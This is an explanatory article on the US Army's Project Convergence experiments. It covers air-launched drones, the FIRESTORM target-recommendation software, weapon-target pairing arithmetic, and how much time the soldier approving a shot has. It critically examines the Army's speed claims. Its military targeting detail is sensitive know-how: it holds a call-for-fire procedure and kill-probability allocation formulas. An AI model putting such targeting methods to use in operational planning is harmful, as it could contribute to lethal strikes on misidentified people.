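# Air-launched drone teams and the soldier's approval to fire in the US Army's Project Convergence

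## What are Project Convergence and air-launched effects?

Project Convergence is a series of US Army field experiments that link sensors to weapons through software. The Army held the first in 2020 at a desert range in Arizona and the sixth in July 2026 at Fort Irwin, California. Small drones have been part of the experiments from the start. Launched from helicopters and vehicles, they look for targets ahead of the force and pass what they find to guns, missiles or other drones. The Army's main aim at first was to shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it, so it is important to know at what point a soldier approves the shot and what that soldier has time to check.

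General John Murray announced the series on 10 September 2020, when he led Army Futures Command, the headquarters responsible for modernising the Army. Murray argued that an army would be too slow if it fought the next twenty years as it had fought the last twenty, according to *Campaign of learning*, Reinier's (2020) report for the Army. His deputy, Lieutenant General Jim Richardson, wanted decisions that used to take days to be made in minutes. The Army planned to run small experiments through the year, as often as every two weeks, and finish with one large "capstone" event. People usually use the name Project Convergence for the capstones.

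Murray and Hagner (2021) made a fuller case a year later in *Project Convergence*, an article for a military journal. They worry that China and Russia are closing the gap with the American military. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had asked for weapons ten times more lethal than the ones they replace, but Murray and Hagner think that making each weapon ten times better on its own would cost too much. They propose making the main weapons about four times better and getting the rest of the improvement by connecting them. They give no calculation for that split, so it is best read as an ambition.

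They also wanted to avoid repeating two earlier failures. In Future Combat Systems, a programme to design a whole brigade of networked equipment, the Army fixed requirements on the assumption that immature technology would be ready on schedule. The later Network Integration Evaluations gave soldiers mature equipment, but the Army had written the requirements for each item before checking whether the items worked together. In Project Convergence, soldiers and engineers try things together first, and the Army writes requirements afterwards.

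Project Convergence is also the Army's part of a larger Pentagon plan, Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). The Congressional Research Service report *The Army's Project Convergence* (2022) says JADC2 is meant to connect the sensors and weapons of all the military services in a single network, which could "theoretically" respond faster to a strong opponent. An Air Force jet could then find a target for an Army gun, or the Army could find one for the jet. The Air Force's part of the plan is the Advanced Battle Management System, and the Navy's is Project Overmatch.

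The organiser of Project Convergence has changed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Army closed Army Futures Command on 2 October 2025 and merged it with its training command into a new Transformation and Training Command. The Army activated a Futures and Concepts Command under that headquarters in February 2026, and its commander, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, directed the 2026 event (U.S. Army, 2026).

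### The six events

| Event | Dates | Main places | People | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC20 | 11 August–18 September 2020; demonstrations on 21 and 23 September | Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona | about 500, or more than 800 | 34 |
| PC21 | October–November 2021 | Yuma; White Sands Missile Range, New Mexico | about 1,500, or about 7,000 | 107 to 110 |
| PC22 | October–November 2022 | Camp Pendleton, then Fort Irwin, California | about 3,000, then about 4,000 | 250 to 300 |
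| PC-C4 | 23 February–20 March 2024 | Camp Pendleton, then Fort Irwin | more than 4,000 | more than 200 |
| PC-C5 | March–April 2025 | Fort Irwin and other western ranges, then Hawaii and the Pacific | more than 6,000 | – |
| PC-C6 | 20–29 July 2026 | Fort Irwin | about 10,000 | more than 90 |

Most of these figures come from the Army's own news service, and some conflict. The Congressional Research Service says PC20 ended on 1 September and involved about 500 people. That date is almost certainly too early, since Reinier's article of 10 September describes the event as still running. Lacdan (2020), in *Army to build on results from first Project Convergence exercise*, says it ended on 18 September, with more than 800 soldiers and civilians taking part, and lists demonstrations on 21 and 23 September. Roque (2020), reporting for the defence publisher Janes, also gives 18 September and counts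 34 technologies.

The figures differ more for PC21. The Congressional Research Service reports about 7,000 people and 107 technologies, with the main live firing between 12 October and 10 November. Thompson (2021), in *Army assesses wins, challenges as PC21 experimentation comes to a close*, gives roughly 1,500 participants over six weeks, and Defense One (2021) reports 110 technologies. The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence 21 at Yuma Proving Ground points way to Army* mentions 1,500 to 2,000 additional people on the ground "at any given time", so the 7,000 figure probably covers everyone who took part at any site.

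*Project Convergence 2022* (Lacdan, 2022) reports that PC22 involved about 3,000 people in the first phase, about 4,000 in the second and about 300 technologies. Some people may have attended both phases, so adding the two numbers could count them twice. *PC22 experimentation furthers US, partner military efforts to dominate future battlefield* (Thompson, 2022) puts the number of technologies at more than 250.

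The PC-C4 counts are from Murch's *Transforming DOD* (2024), and the dates are from the U.S. Army's *Army announces Project Convergence Capstone 4* (2024). Enoch and Miller's *Project Convergence Capstone 5 experiments at NTC* (2025) gives the headcount for PC-C5 but not the number of technologies. PC-C5 began at Fort Irwin. Enoch's *PC-C5 Scenario B seeks to boost lethality in the Pacific* (2025) describes the second half, which the Army ran from Hawaii. For PC-C6, the U.S. Army promised over 100 technologies in *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (2026). After the event began, Borgeson reported more than 90 technologies and about 10,000 participants in *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation* (2026).

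After 2022 the events grew, but the Army tested fewer technologies at them. By 2026 it was mainly testing a prototype network and data system called Next Generation Command and Control, with a whole division using it.

### Drones that other aircraft launch

"Effect" is military shorthand for whatever a weapon, a jammer or a decoy does to an enemy. An air-launched effect is a small drone that an aircraft releases to do such a job. The Aviationist's *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700* (2026) lists surveillance, targeting, electronic warfare (listening to or jamming radio and radar) and relaying communications among the jobs. Inside Unmanned Systems' *ALEs* quotes an Army fact sheet that adds "lethal effects", meaning that some of the drones carry a warhead or otherwise attack. The Army also wanted to launch the drones from trucks and other ground vehicles, which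 is one reason "air" later dropped out of the name. DVIDS, the military's media service, calls them "launched effects".

The original idea paired the drones with a scout helicopter the Army was then planning. Janes (2020) reported that the drones would enter the area covered by enemy air defences and confuse the defenders so that friendly forces could move. Any aircraft the enemy shot down would be a small drone rather than a crewed helicopter. The Army divided the work into four groups: disrupt, decoy, lethal, and "detect, identify, locate and report". The last group matters most for passing target information to a gun.

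Detecting means noticing that something is there, such as a radar signal or a warm shape under a net. Identifying means working out what it is and whose it is. A drone might detect a truck without establishing whether it carries missiles or food. Locating means fixing the position precisely enough for the weapon that will be used. An unguided shell needs a more precise fix than a missile that can search for its target on arrival. Reporting means sending this information to a person or machine that can act on it. A mistake in identification does the most harm here because it can pass through every later step unnoticed, since accurate coordinates don't show that the truck is the wrong one.

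In the early experiments, the Army used a drone named the ALTIUS-600 in place of the air-launched effects it hoped to buy later. ALTIUS stands for "Air-Launched, Tube-Integrated, Unmanned System", because the drone leaves the aircraft from a tube. Area-I, which Anduril later bought, made the drone. In early March 2020, according to an Army text that HeliHub (2020) republished, a team at Yuma launched it from a helicopter and from a moving ground vehicle. Airforce Technology identifies the helicopter as a Black Hawk, the Army's standard transport helicopter, and adds a launch from a Gray Eagle in June 2020. It lists the ALTIUS-600's uses as reconnaissance, signals intelligence, electronic warfare and action against other drones. The Army had therefore already shown that the launch worked before PC20 that August.

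The Gray Eagle, or MQ-1C, is a much larger Army drone that carries both sensors and missiles, so it can fill several roles. It can carry an ALTIUS-600 to the launch point, as it did in June 2020. The Congressional Research Service's account of PC20 also describes Gray Eagles searching for targets alongside satellites, and lists a Gray Eagle among the weapons that could then attack those targets.

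### Swarms and shared networks

Roque reported that several ALTIUS-600s at PC20 communicated and passed target information to other drones such as the Gray Eagle. The Army called this "unmanned-unmanned teaming". The word "swarm" is more useful if it doesn't cover every group of drones that works together this way.

A swarm is a group whose members coordinate by exchanging positions and tasks and adjusting to what the others are doing. Drones that only share a network may do none of this. Suppose four drones each search a quarter of a valley and send pictures to the same digital map, and the enemy shoots one down. If they only share a network, the lost drone's quarter goes unsearched until a person notices and redirects another drone. In a swarm, the remaining three divide that quarter between them. Drones that pass target coordinates to one another fall somewhere in between, since one can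 relay coordinates to another without either changing how it flies.

Press accounts rarely keep to this distinction. Defense One's *Army's latest networked-warfare experiment 'took back' Fort Irwin* (2025) reports that unmanned boats "swarmed" enemy ships off San Diego during PC-C5. A reader can tell from the verb that there were several boats, but not whether they coordinated their own movements or each had a person steering it.

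### An ordinary call for fire

This machinery competes with the call for fire, which armies have long carried out by voice. It is the standard request an observer makes for artillery to engage a target. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Call for Indirect Fire*, a student handout for new officers, explains the procedure step by step. Army practice is similar because allied agreements standardise the procedure, as an older Marine Corps artillery manual records.

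The forward observer sees the target and reports it to the fire direction centre, which turns the report into settings for the guns. The firing unit applies those settings and shoots.

The observer first has to work out where the target is, from its direction and distance. Artillery measures direction in mils, of which there are 6,400 in a circle, because the arithmetic is then simple:

W = (R / 1000) × M

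Here R is the range in metres, M is an angle in mils, and W is the sideways distance in metres that the angle covers at that range. The handout gives an ordinary hand compass an accuracy of 50 mils either way, so an observer using one can misplace a target 2,000 metres away by 2 × 50 = 100 metres sideways. Misjudging the distance adds further error, and the handout describes distance as normally harder to judge than direction. Much of a drone's appeal is that it may locate targets more accurately than a person with a compass.

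The observer then calls the fire direction centre in three short radio transmissions. The first identifies the caller and the type of mission, and the second gives the target's location. In the third, the observer describes the target, states whether friendly troops are close by (within 600 metres, for mortars and artillery), and can request a type of ammunition or a time of firing. The centre reads back each transmission, and an observer who hears a mistake announces a correction and sends that whole transmission again. In the handout's example, the observer gave a distance of 2,000 metres instead of 3,000. Without a correction, the aiming point would have been a kilometre too close to the observer.

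The call is "a request, not an order", according to the handout. The centre decides which unit will fire, how many rounds it will fire, and whether to change anything the observer asked for. It sends those decisions in a "message to observer", which the observer reads back. The centre computes the guns' settings and sends them to the guns with the commands to fire. If the target's location is uncertain, one gun fires single rounds while the observer corrects the aim, and the other guns join in once the rounds land close enough.

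By then, several people have handled the same target. The observer has judged that it is an enemy and worth shooting at. The staff of the fire direction centre have checked the message and committed the guns, and the gun crew has set the weapon. Somebody also has to keep friendly aircraft out of the way. Murray and Hagner list this among the functions of FIRESTORM, the software the Army used in 2020 to recommend which weapon should engage which target.

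Murray and Hagner put the time for a traditional call for fire at 10 to 20 minutes, the baseline for the Army's later claims of 20 or 30 seconds. Software can save time by passing the same information between the same people faster, so that nobody has to copy coordinates from a radio onto a map. It can also save time by removing some of the points at which a person looked at the information and could have objected. A single figure for the time saved does not show how much came from each.

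### In the loop and on the loop

A system that can act by itself has a "human in the loop" if it waits for a person's approval before acting, and a "human on the loop" if it acts unless a person stops it.

The call for fire is a close comparison. An observer who asks for fire "at my command" is in the loop, because the guns stay ready but do not fire until the observer gives the order. If the guns instead fired at a set time unless the observer called a halt, the observer would be on the loop. When the observer does nothing, perhaps because the radio has failed or three other messages arrived at once, the guns fire only in the second arrangement. Neither term specifies how much the person can see or how long they have to think, so a soldier whose approval is required is still formally in the loop even with only two seconds and a dot on a map.

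Murray and Hagner use both phrases without defining them. They write that a person always makes the decision and that this is Army policy, which best fits a human in the loop. They call the choice between the two important for deciding how to use AI, but add that "we first need to prove that we can develop the loop".

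## How did a target get from a drone to a gun in the 2020 experiment?

In August and September 2020 the Army spent about six weeks at Yuma getting satellites, drones, software and guns to exchange data. It showed visitors the result on 21 and 23 September. The scenario was a three-phase land invasion set in 2035. The Army first broke through the enemy's air defences ("penetrate"), then destroyed the rest of them ("disintegrate"), and then sent in ground vehicles ("exploit"). C4ISRNET, a trade publication on military electronics, describes ten operators running the demonstration from monitors at the front of a small warehouse.

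Six programs did most of the work:

| Program | Where it ran | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Ground station in Washington state | Finds targets in satellite images and other intelligence |
| Dead Center | Aboard a Gray Eagle | Finds targets in the aircraft's own sensor data |
| Maven software | Aboard the same Gray Eagle | Finds targets in video |
| Tactical Assault Kit | Operators' computers and soldiers' phones | Shows friendly and enemy forces on a shared map |
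| FIRESTORM | Within the Tactical Assault Kit | Ranks targets and recommends a weapon for each |
| AFATDS | With the artillery | Receives target data and handles the fire mission |

### From a satellite to a cannon

The first engagement began with the Army asking other agencies for intelligence about an area, because it does not operate its own satellites. Willie Nelson, who led Army Futures Command's work on space, said in Breaking Defense's *Pushing Data 'From Space To Mud'* (2020) that the answers came back very quickly but people still had to assign the satellites. The Army drew on satellite data more than 350 times in the six weeks, according to AFCEA's *Artificial Intelligence Helps Define Army's Future*.

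A satellite in low orbit took images of the range and sent them to Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state, more than 2,000 km north of Yuma. In the experiment, the base represented the headquarters for a whole theatre of war. Its ground station stood in for TITAN, a planned Army station that would bring together intelligence from many sources.

Prometheus, the software that ran there, uses machine learning to recognise possible threats and supply their coordinates (Suits, 2020, *AI software prototype expedites Army sensor, shooter capabilities*). Nelson said analysts in the United States would otherwise have needed hours to go through the images. The Army had received a first version in 2019 and used it in Germany in early 2020 to pass targets to howitzers and rocket launchers.

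An Army official at Yuma told C4ISRNET that Prometheus's accuracy was still improving. In some engagements, operators sent a drone to confirm what it had found. The drone sees the object later and from another angle, so a decoy that fools a satellite might not fool the drone. This check takes time and needs a drone within reach. C4ISRNET doesn't report how often the drone's view contradicted Prometheus, which would have been the best available measure of the software's errors. The Army was also still working on protection against deliberate deception. Suits quotes Alexander Miller, a science adviser on the Army's intelligence staff, who wanted the software to treat a report of a tank on water as doubtful.

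The target data then had to reach Yuma. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* reports that an operator at the ground station sent it in a message. C4ISRNET describes new threats appearing on the map automatically. Both accounts can be right if a person released the message and software then put the threats on the map.

The ground terminal gave positions as eight-digit grid references, but AFATDS, the artillery's fire-control software, needed ten digits. A soldier told Breaking Defense that until engineers finished a software patch, the operator had to "go in there and add a zero".

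The zeros are easy to misplace. The first half of a grid reference gives the distance east and the second half the distance north, so one zero must go at the end of each half. The reference 1234 5678 should become 12340 56780. If a tired operator puts both zeros at the end, it becomes 12345 67800, which is about 11 km too far north. Even the correct version looks more precise than it is, because the original eight digits fix a position only to the nearest 10 metres.

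Once the target was on the map, FIRESTORM recommended the Extended Range Cannon, a prototype howitzer. The operators approved the recommendation, and the cannon fired at the target 40 km away.

Accounts differ on which program recognised the target. Stars and Stripes, a newspaper for the US military, reported on a similar engagement on 21 September and credited FIRESTORM with identifying the object as an air-defence weapon. Prometheus is the likelier candidate, because Suits describes recognising threats as its purpose and C4ISRNET's step-by-step account of the 23 September engagement matches that description.

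### From a helicopter to a Gray Eagle

Aviation Week describes a second engagement in the same phase. A helicopter standing in for the Army's planned scout aircraft found the enemy's air-defence command post, in this case a wheeled amphibious armoured vehicle. The helicopter launched small drones, which formed a relay network reaching beyond 50 km. A Gray Eagle then flew in by itself at 300 feet and hit the vehicle with a Hellfire missile.

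A Gray Eagle normally operates at about 10,000 feet. Flying so low probably helped it stay out of sight of radar, but it also made radio contact harder. Over flat ground, an antenna at ground level loses an aircraft below the horizon at a distance of roughly

d = 4.12 × √h

where h is the aircraft's height in metres and d is in kilometres. At 10,000 feet (3,048 metres) the limit is about 227 km. At 300 feet (91 metres) it is about 39 km. A Gray Eagle attacking at that height more than 50 km away would therefore need something higher up to pass its signals on, and the small drones could do this.

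Aviation Week reports that Dead Center, an object-detection program, found the command vehicle from the helicopter, but C4ISRNET places the program aboard a Gray Eagle. The helicopter may have carried a copy, or a Gray Eagle may have stood in for the helicopter. Defense News (2020) reports that a Gray Eagle did stand in for the helicopter in the final shot of the campaign, when a soldier on the ground took control of the Gray Eagle's Hellfire and fired it.

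Dead Center processed the sensor data on the aircraft, so the Gray Eagle did not have to send raw data to a command post for analysis. The Gray Eagle also carried software from Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to use AI on drone video. The two systems' functions overlapped, and an Army officer told C4ISRNET that carrying both let the Army compare them. In the third phase, a smaller drone, Tarot, carried aided target recognition software and detected infantry fighting vehicles.

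Processing drone video normally takes many people. In a 2019 trial of the Army's drone-control software, machine learning removed the need for roughly 30 people at a time, according to C4ISRNET (2019). Processing the video on board the drone also saves radio capacity, because a short message with a position and a label takes very few bits, compared with millions every second for live video. But the person who receives the message gets the software's conclusion without the evidence. Operators at Yuma could call up images and live video from the map, but only over the same network, using the capacity that the short messages saved.

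### From small drones to the cannon

The closest example of a small drone finding a target for a gun came in the "disintegrate" phase. An aircraft carrying air-launched drones searched for the remaining air defences and sent its findings back through the drones' network. FIRESTORM recommended the cannon, which hit a rocket launcher about 56 km away, Aviation Week reports.

In this phase, the drones relayed messages and also refined the target's location without GPS and passed it back to the cannon, Defense News reports. Brigadier General Walter Rugen, who led the aviation team, explained in Breaking Defense's *Kill Chain In The Sky With Data* that the network then combined the drones' reports with other data, updated the map, matched the target with a weapon and loaded the target data into AFATDS. This replaced the spoken exchange of an ordinary call for fire.

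Soldiers could also use the map on a phone or laptop to point a drone's sensors, change its course or order it to strike. When they didn't intervene, a drone could steer itself around bad weather and suspected missile sites.

### What FIRESTORM did

FIRESTORM came from Picatinny Arsenal, an Army weapons laboratory in New Jersey, where engineers had worked on it for a couple of years. Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who ran the Yuma event, learned of it in July 2019. Murray and Hagner write that the work at Yuma raised it from level 3 to level 6 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technical readiness. Level 3 is roughly a laboratory proof of concept, and level 6 is a prototype that has worked in realistic conditions.

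Coffman explained FIRESTORM's functions in Breaking Defense's *A Slew To A Kill* (2020). It filled in the shared map, ranked targets, worked out which units could best attack them and sent target data to those units' weapons. Some trucks at Yuma had a remotely operated gun on the roof, which FIRESTORM could turn towards a target. The gunner inside then looked through the sights and decided whether to fire. FIRESTORM also prevented operators from unknowingly firing several weapons at the same target, which they would otherwise have sorted out by telephone.

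The 2020 version of FIRESTORM, which officers called a "computer brain", may have been fairly simple. Ketula Patel, its programme manager, said in AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* that it used a decision tree with only one "decision node" that year. A decision tree is a series of tests in which each result leads to another test or to an answer, so one node would normally mean one test. It is hard to see how one test could use the terrain, weather, video and target coordinates that The National Interest's *Firestorm* lists among the system's inputs, unless it combined them in a single score. Patel may instead have meant that the software supported only one kind of decision.

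Nobody measured whether FIRESTORM's recommendations were good. Patel regarded choosing the best weapon, rather than any available one, as a main benefit of the system, but said in 2021 that her team did not yet have figures for this and planned to get them from simulations in the 2022 financial year. The Yuma engagements therefore show that FIRESTORM could produce a recommendation that operators were willing to accept, but not that it chose better than an experienced artillery officer would have.

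### The arithmetic of weapon-target pairing

FIRESTORM's own algorithm is not public, but the general problem is an old one. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, gives the textbook version. With weapons numbered i and targets numbered j, the aim is to choose the number of shots so as to

maximise Σ_j V_j [1 − Π_i (1 − p_ij)^x_ij]

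V_j is the value of destroying target j, p_ij is the chance that one shot from weapon i destroys it, and x_ij is the number of shots that weapon fires at it. Each shot fails with probability 1 − p_ij, and multiplying these probabilities together (Π) gives the chance that every shot at the target fails. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds. The formula multiplies that chance by the target's value and adds up the results for all targets (Σ). No weapon can fire more shots than it has.

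An invented example shows how it works. A missile launcher is worth 10 and a tank is worth 6. The Army has a cannon and a missile, with one shot each. The cannon has a 0.8 chance of destroying the launcher and a 0.5 chance of destroying the tank. The missile's chances are 0.7 and 0.9. If both weapons fire, there are four plans:

| Plan | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Cannon on launcher, missile on tank | 10 × 0.8 + 6 × 0.9 | 13.4 |
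| Missile on launcher, cannon on tank | 10 × 0.7 + 6 × 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Both on launcher | 10 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.3) | 9.4 |
| Both on tank | 6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.1) | 5.7 |

Firing both weapons at the launcher raises the chance of destroying it from 0.8 to 0.94, but that adds only 1.4 points to the cannon's 8, because the missile helps only when the cannon misses. Used on the tank, the same missile adds 5.4 points. Firing both at the launcher would be the better plan only if a commander valued the tank at less than about 1.6. The choice therefore depends heavily on the values, and a person has to set them or write the rule that does.

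The multiplication is correct only if the shots fail independently. Suppose every cannon miss comes from wrong coordinates, and the missile uses the same coordinates. The missile then misses whenever the cannon does, so firing both gives a 0.8 chance of destroying the launcher instead of 0.94, and the score falls from 9.4 to 8. Independence is doubtful in a system like the one at Yuma, where many weapons depended on the same sensors and network.

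The formula also leaves out the chance that a target has been misidentified. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that the "launcher" is a civilian lorry, and that destroying a lorry does harm worth H points. The cannon's shot is then worth 0.8 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × H), which is negative if H is more than 15. But the textbook score for the best plan stays at 13.4 however large H is. Unless the programmers add a term for this harm, only the person who approves the target can take it into account.

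Before FIRESTORM, Picatinny engineers had published a different approach in *Optimization of Weapon–Target Pairings Based on Kill Probabilities* (Bogdanowicz, Tolano and colleagues, 2013). Their algorithm takes the chance of destruction that the commander wants for each target and assigns just enough weapons to reach it, so that removing any one of them would bring the chance below the required level. In the example, a commander who wants a 0.9 chance of destroying the launcher needs both weapons, while one who accepts 0.75 needs only the cannon. The algorithm handled up to 120 weapons and 120 targets in milliseconds, and its solutions were on average 26.8 per cent better than those of simpler "greedy" methods. One co-author, K. Patel of Picatinny, may have been the later manager of FIRESTORM, but this does not establish that FIRESTORM used the algorithm.

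Matching weapons to targets is hard to solve exactly when there are many of each. Two weapons and two targets allow four ways to assign the weapons, but ten of each allow ten billion. *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best recent methods can handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets if all the targets are known at the start. The Yuma demonstrations had far fewer, so the calculation was probably not the hard part.

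In a real battle new targets keep appearing, so it may be better to save a missile for a later one. Pytlak and colleagues call this the dynamic version of the problem, and they tackle it by planning several stages ahead and revising the plan as events unfold. Enemies kept appearing during the third phase at Yuma, but Coffman and Patel did not say whether FIRESTORM could recommend holding a weapon back.

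Picatinny later applied pairing to attack drones. *Army software enables quicker precision drone strikes against threats* (Kowal and Rider, 2025) describes an add-on for the Tactical Assault Kit that matches drones with targets based on factors including range, chance of a kill, ammunition use and remaining battery life. A platoon leader enters the commander's guidance, and operators at a ground station control the drones.

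### The misses on 23 September

The Army missed two targets in front of its visitors on 23 September, C4ISRNET reports. In the first case, one Gray Eagle identified a target and sent a second the order to drop a glide munition, an unpowered, steerable bomb. The first aircraft was supposed to guide the bomb over the network, but it lost the connection and the bomb missed. This arrangement let the aircraft carrying the weapon stay farther from the enemy, but unlike an ordinary shell, the weapon needed a working link after its release.

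In the second case, a shell from the Extended Range Cannon landed beside its target and failed to explode. The Army had not previously filled this type of shell with high explosive and fired it at targets. Brigadier General John Rafferty, who oversaw the Army's long-range weapons, said the shells were accurate but "didn't go off every time", which suggests there were other duds during the six weeks.

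Roque (2020), who was there, describes multiple misfires and growing tension, with people asking whether the network was the single point of failure. The network was the point of failure for the glide bomb, but it can't have been for the shell, which landed beside its target and so must have received good enough coordinates.

The generals described the network somewhat differently. Coffman said the Army had built it from the ground up for the experiment, and that it would not be "sufficient to scale". General James McConville, the Army's chief of staff, said it was basically the network the Army was designing for a brigade, and that nobody had designed it for such distances or so little radio capacity. Murray insisted to reporters that it was "not the weak link", but acknowledged that the Army had trouble connecting ground equipment to aircraft, while ground-to-ground and air-to-air links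 worked well. The small drones provided that link between ground and air, and crosswinds kept aircraft on the ground on many days.

Coffman called the target recognition "brittle", meaning that it could fail when conditions changed, and wanted it trained further for use from vehicles moving over rough ground. The Army had collected more than 3.5 million images of friendly and enemy tanks and other vehicles in preparation. The targets on the range were mock-ups that the Army had chosen and placed itself, which were presumably easier to recognize than hidden or unfamiliar enemy vehicles would be.

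Engineers kept all this working by revising code every night. Murray and Hagner estimate that the same work would have taken months of exchanges between separate laboratories. Aviation Week reported that Army personnel and Carnegie Mellon University staff sat side by side in the desert, updating algorithms as the experiment ran. Rugen said some people worked 20 hours a day. When a Marine Corps F-35B fighter arrived, it could not communicate with ground troops. By the end of the experiment, it was sending them targets and attacking targets they had found.

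This was a sensible way to run an experiment, but it makes the results harder to apply to an ordinary unit, which would have to fight with whatever code it had that day. Ryan McCarthy, then Secretary of the Army, concluded that the Army would need software engineers near the front and would have to produce "hundreds" of them.

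## What did the claim of "20 minutes to 20 seconds" measure?

After PC20, Army officials said they had cut the sensor-to-shooter time from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. C4ISRNET defines this as the time between collecting data on a target and ordering a weapon to engage it. The 20 seconds therefore ended before the cannon fired and before anyone could know whether the shell had hit.

Others applied the same figures to different intervals. Roque's *Lessons learned* describes the goal as a shorter "decision-making cycle". The National Interest's *The Army's Project Convergence Takes Targeting to the Speed of Light* applies them to identifying a target and choosing the best weapon. Speaking after PC21 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Lieutenant General Richardson used a much longer interval, from seeing a target to putting rounds on it.

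### The published times

| Source | Start | End | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4ISRNET | A sensor collects data | Someone orders a weapon to engage | 20 minutes | 20 seconds |
| The National Interest | Identifying a target | Choosing the weapon | 20 minutes | 20 seconds |
| Congressional Research Service | Satellites and drones sense the target | A weapon system at Yuma has the data to engage it | – | 20 seconds |
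| Murray and Hagner | "Sensor" | "Shooter" | 10 to 20 minutes | under 30 seconds |
| AFCEA | Not stated | Data gets back to "warfighters" | almost 20 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Stars and Stripes | A satellite spots an object | The cannon fires | – | under 1 minute |
| Richardson | A soldier sees the enemy | Rounds reach the target | 14 minutes on average | "seconds" |

The figures for 2020 could all be correct, but only if FIRESTORM's times of 32 seconds and less than 30 seconds come from different runs or cover different intervals. AFCEA also describes its figure in two ways, as the time needed to relay data and as "decision-making time". These differ because a message can arrive in a second and then wait for a minute while somebody thinks about it.

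The size of the improvement depends on which times are compared. According to Fox News, senior developers said the process had gone from "as much as" 20 minutes to "as little as" 20 seconds "in some cases". This compares a slow run of the old process with a fast run of the new one, and makes the new process 60 times faster. Using Murray and Hagner's figures of 10 minutes for a quick traditional mission and 30 seconds for a new one, it would still be 20 times faster.

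Outside observers were more cautious than the Army. The Congressional Research Service writes that the whole sequence was "supposedly" accomplished within 20 seconds. Roque found the chain of events at Yuma hard to follow at times and concluded that the Army had "seemingly achieved" its objective.

The claimed 20 seconds can't include the shell's flight. In the first engagement the target was 40 km from the cannon. A shell averaging 1,000 metres per second would take 40 seconds to travel that far, and a real shell would take longer because air resistance slows it. C4ISRNET reports that the Army went from identifying the target to sending the order in less time than the shell then took to arrive. This is credible, but it's a much weaker claim than 20 seconds, because 40 seconds would also have been less than the flight time.

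Richardson's "seconds" is harder to interpret, because he included the round's flight time. With a mortar firing at a nearby target, the whole process might take well under a minute. For a long-range cannon, "seconds" would have to mean about 90 or 100 seconds.

### Which steps became faster

People in a traditional chain spend much of their time passing information to one another. *Creating a 'kill web'* (Dickstein, 2024) reports that Major John Donaho, at PC-C4 in 2024, complained of "15 telephone operators along the way". These operators passed a message up to someone who could decide, then passed the decision back down to the person who would fire.

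Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025) describes how a target usually moves through a division. The target appears on the Army's intelligence platform, and a "strike cell" of intelligence and artillery staff vets it, largely by hand. The staff of the Joint Air-Ground Integration Center then check the airspace and choose a type of weapon. If they choose artillery, a fire control element picks the unit with the best position and enough ammunition, and sends the target to the fire direction cell that commands the guns. Even if each person needs only a minute, the target can wait at every handover because the next person is busy.

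At Yuma the Army shortened this mostly by getting computers to exchange data directly. It had expected that operators of some systems would have to read information off one screen and type it into another (the "swivel chair" method). Murray said in C4ISRNET's *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020) that the engineers automated these transfers. The rest of the time saved came from sending messages digitally instead of by voice, and from FIRESTORM, which recommended weapons and checked for duplicate fire.

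None of this made the shell fly faster or helped the Army get a satellite into position, which happens before the 20 seconds begin. Gary Lambert, who led the data analysis for PC21, acknowledged at the think-tank discussion that the Army had been "optimizing on the lower end" of the chain, from the satellite down to the weapon. It had partly neglected how hard it is to get a satellite to the right place and keep it there. If a satellite has just passed over, the Army may have to wait for it to come round again. A commander who asks what is behind a hill could therefore wait much longer than 20 seconds for an answer, even if the software works perfectly.

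The Army also left out the work that follows a shot, when somebody has to find out whether the target is destroyed. Colonel Toby Magsig, who directed PC21, said the services had no common message format for reporting this. He worried that an algorithm could keep sending ammunition at a target that was already destroyed. The participants proposed a new format during the experiment. Until the services use something like it, a fast first shot can be followed by slow telephone calls about whether to fire again.

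### Why the network matters so much

Officials told C4ISRNET that the 20-second time depended on the quality of the network and on the number of "hops", or relays, between where a sensor collected the data and where someone used it. Each relay has to receive the message and send it on, and may have to translate it into another format. Magsig counted between 24 and 28 message formats across the services' existing and planned systems.

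Relay delays add up. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each relay takes two seconds and that a person and the software together take ten. The order goes out after 20 seconds with five relays and after 30 with ten. If one relay loses its connection and needs a minute to get it back, the total is at least 80 seconds, and improving FIRESTORM would not shorten that extra minute.

A busy network has a similar effect. On some days at PC21, automatic reports of friendly positions used 96 per cent of the available capacity, according to Magsig. An image that needed one second of the network's full capacity would take 25 seconds to send in the remaining 4 per cent, longer than the 20 seconds the Army gave for the whole chain. A short text message with coordinates would get through much sooner, so the person approving the shot might have the target's position before a picture of it.

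### A time budget

When every other step gets faster, the person's decision takes up a larger share of the total time. If a person takes 10 seconds to approve a target, that is less than 1 per cent of a 20-minute chain, too little to be worth cutting, but it is half of a 20-second chain, which makes it the obvious next thing to cut.

The table extends this example to the moment the shell lands, assuming a 90-second flight. All its divisions of time are invented.

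| Step | Old chain | Fast chain | Fast chain, longer decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving data and choosing a weapon | 1,190 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Person's decision | 10 s | 10 s | 60 s |
| **Time to the order** | **1,200 s** | **20 s** | **70 s** |
| Shell's flight | 90 s | 90 s | 90 s |
| **Time to impact** | **1,290 s** | **110 s** | **160 s** |

The fast chain is 60 times faster than the old one when measured to the order, and about 12 times faster when measured to impact. If the person had a full minute instead of 10 seconds, the chain would still be about 8 times faster to impact, so the Army would keep most of the benefit.

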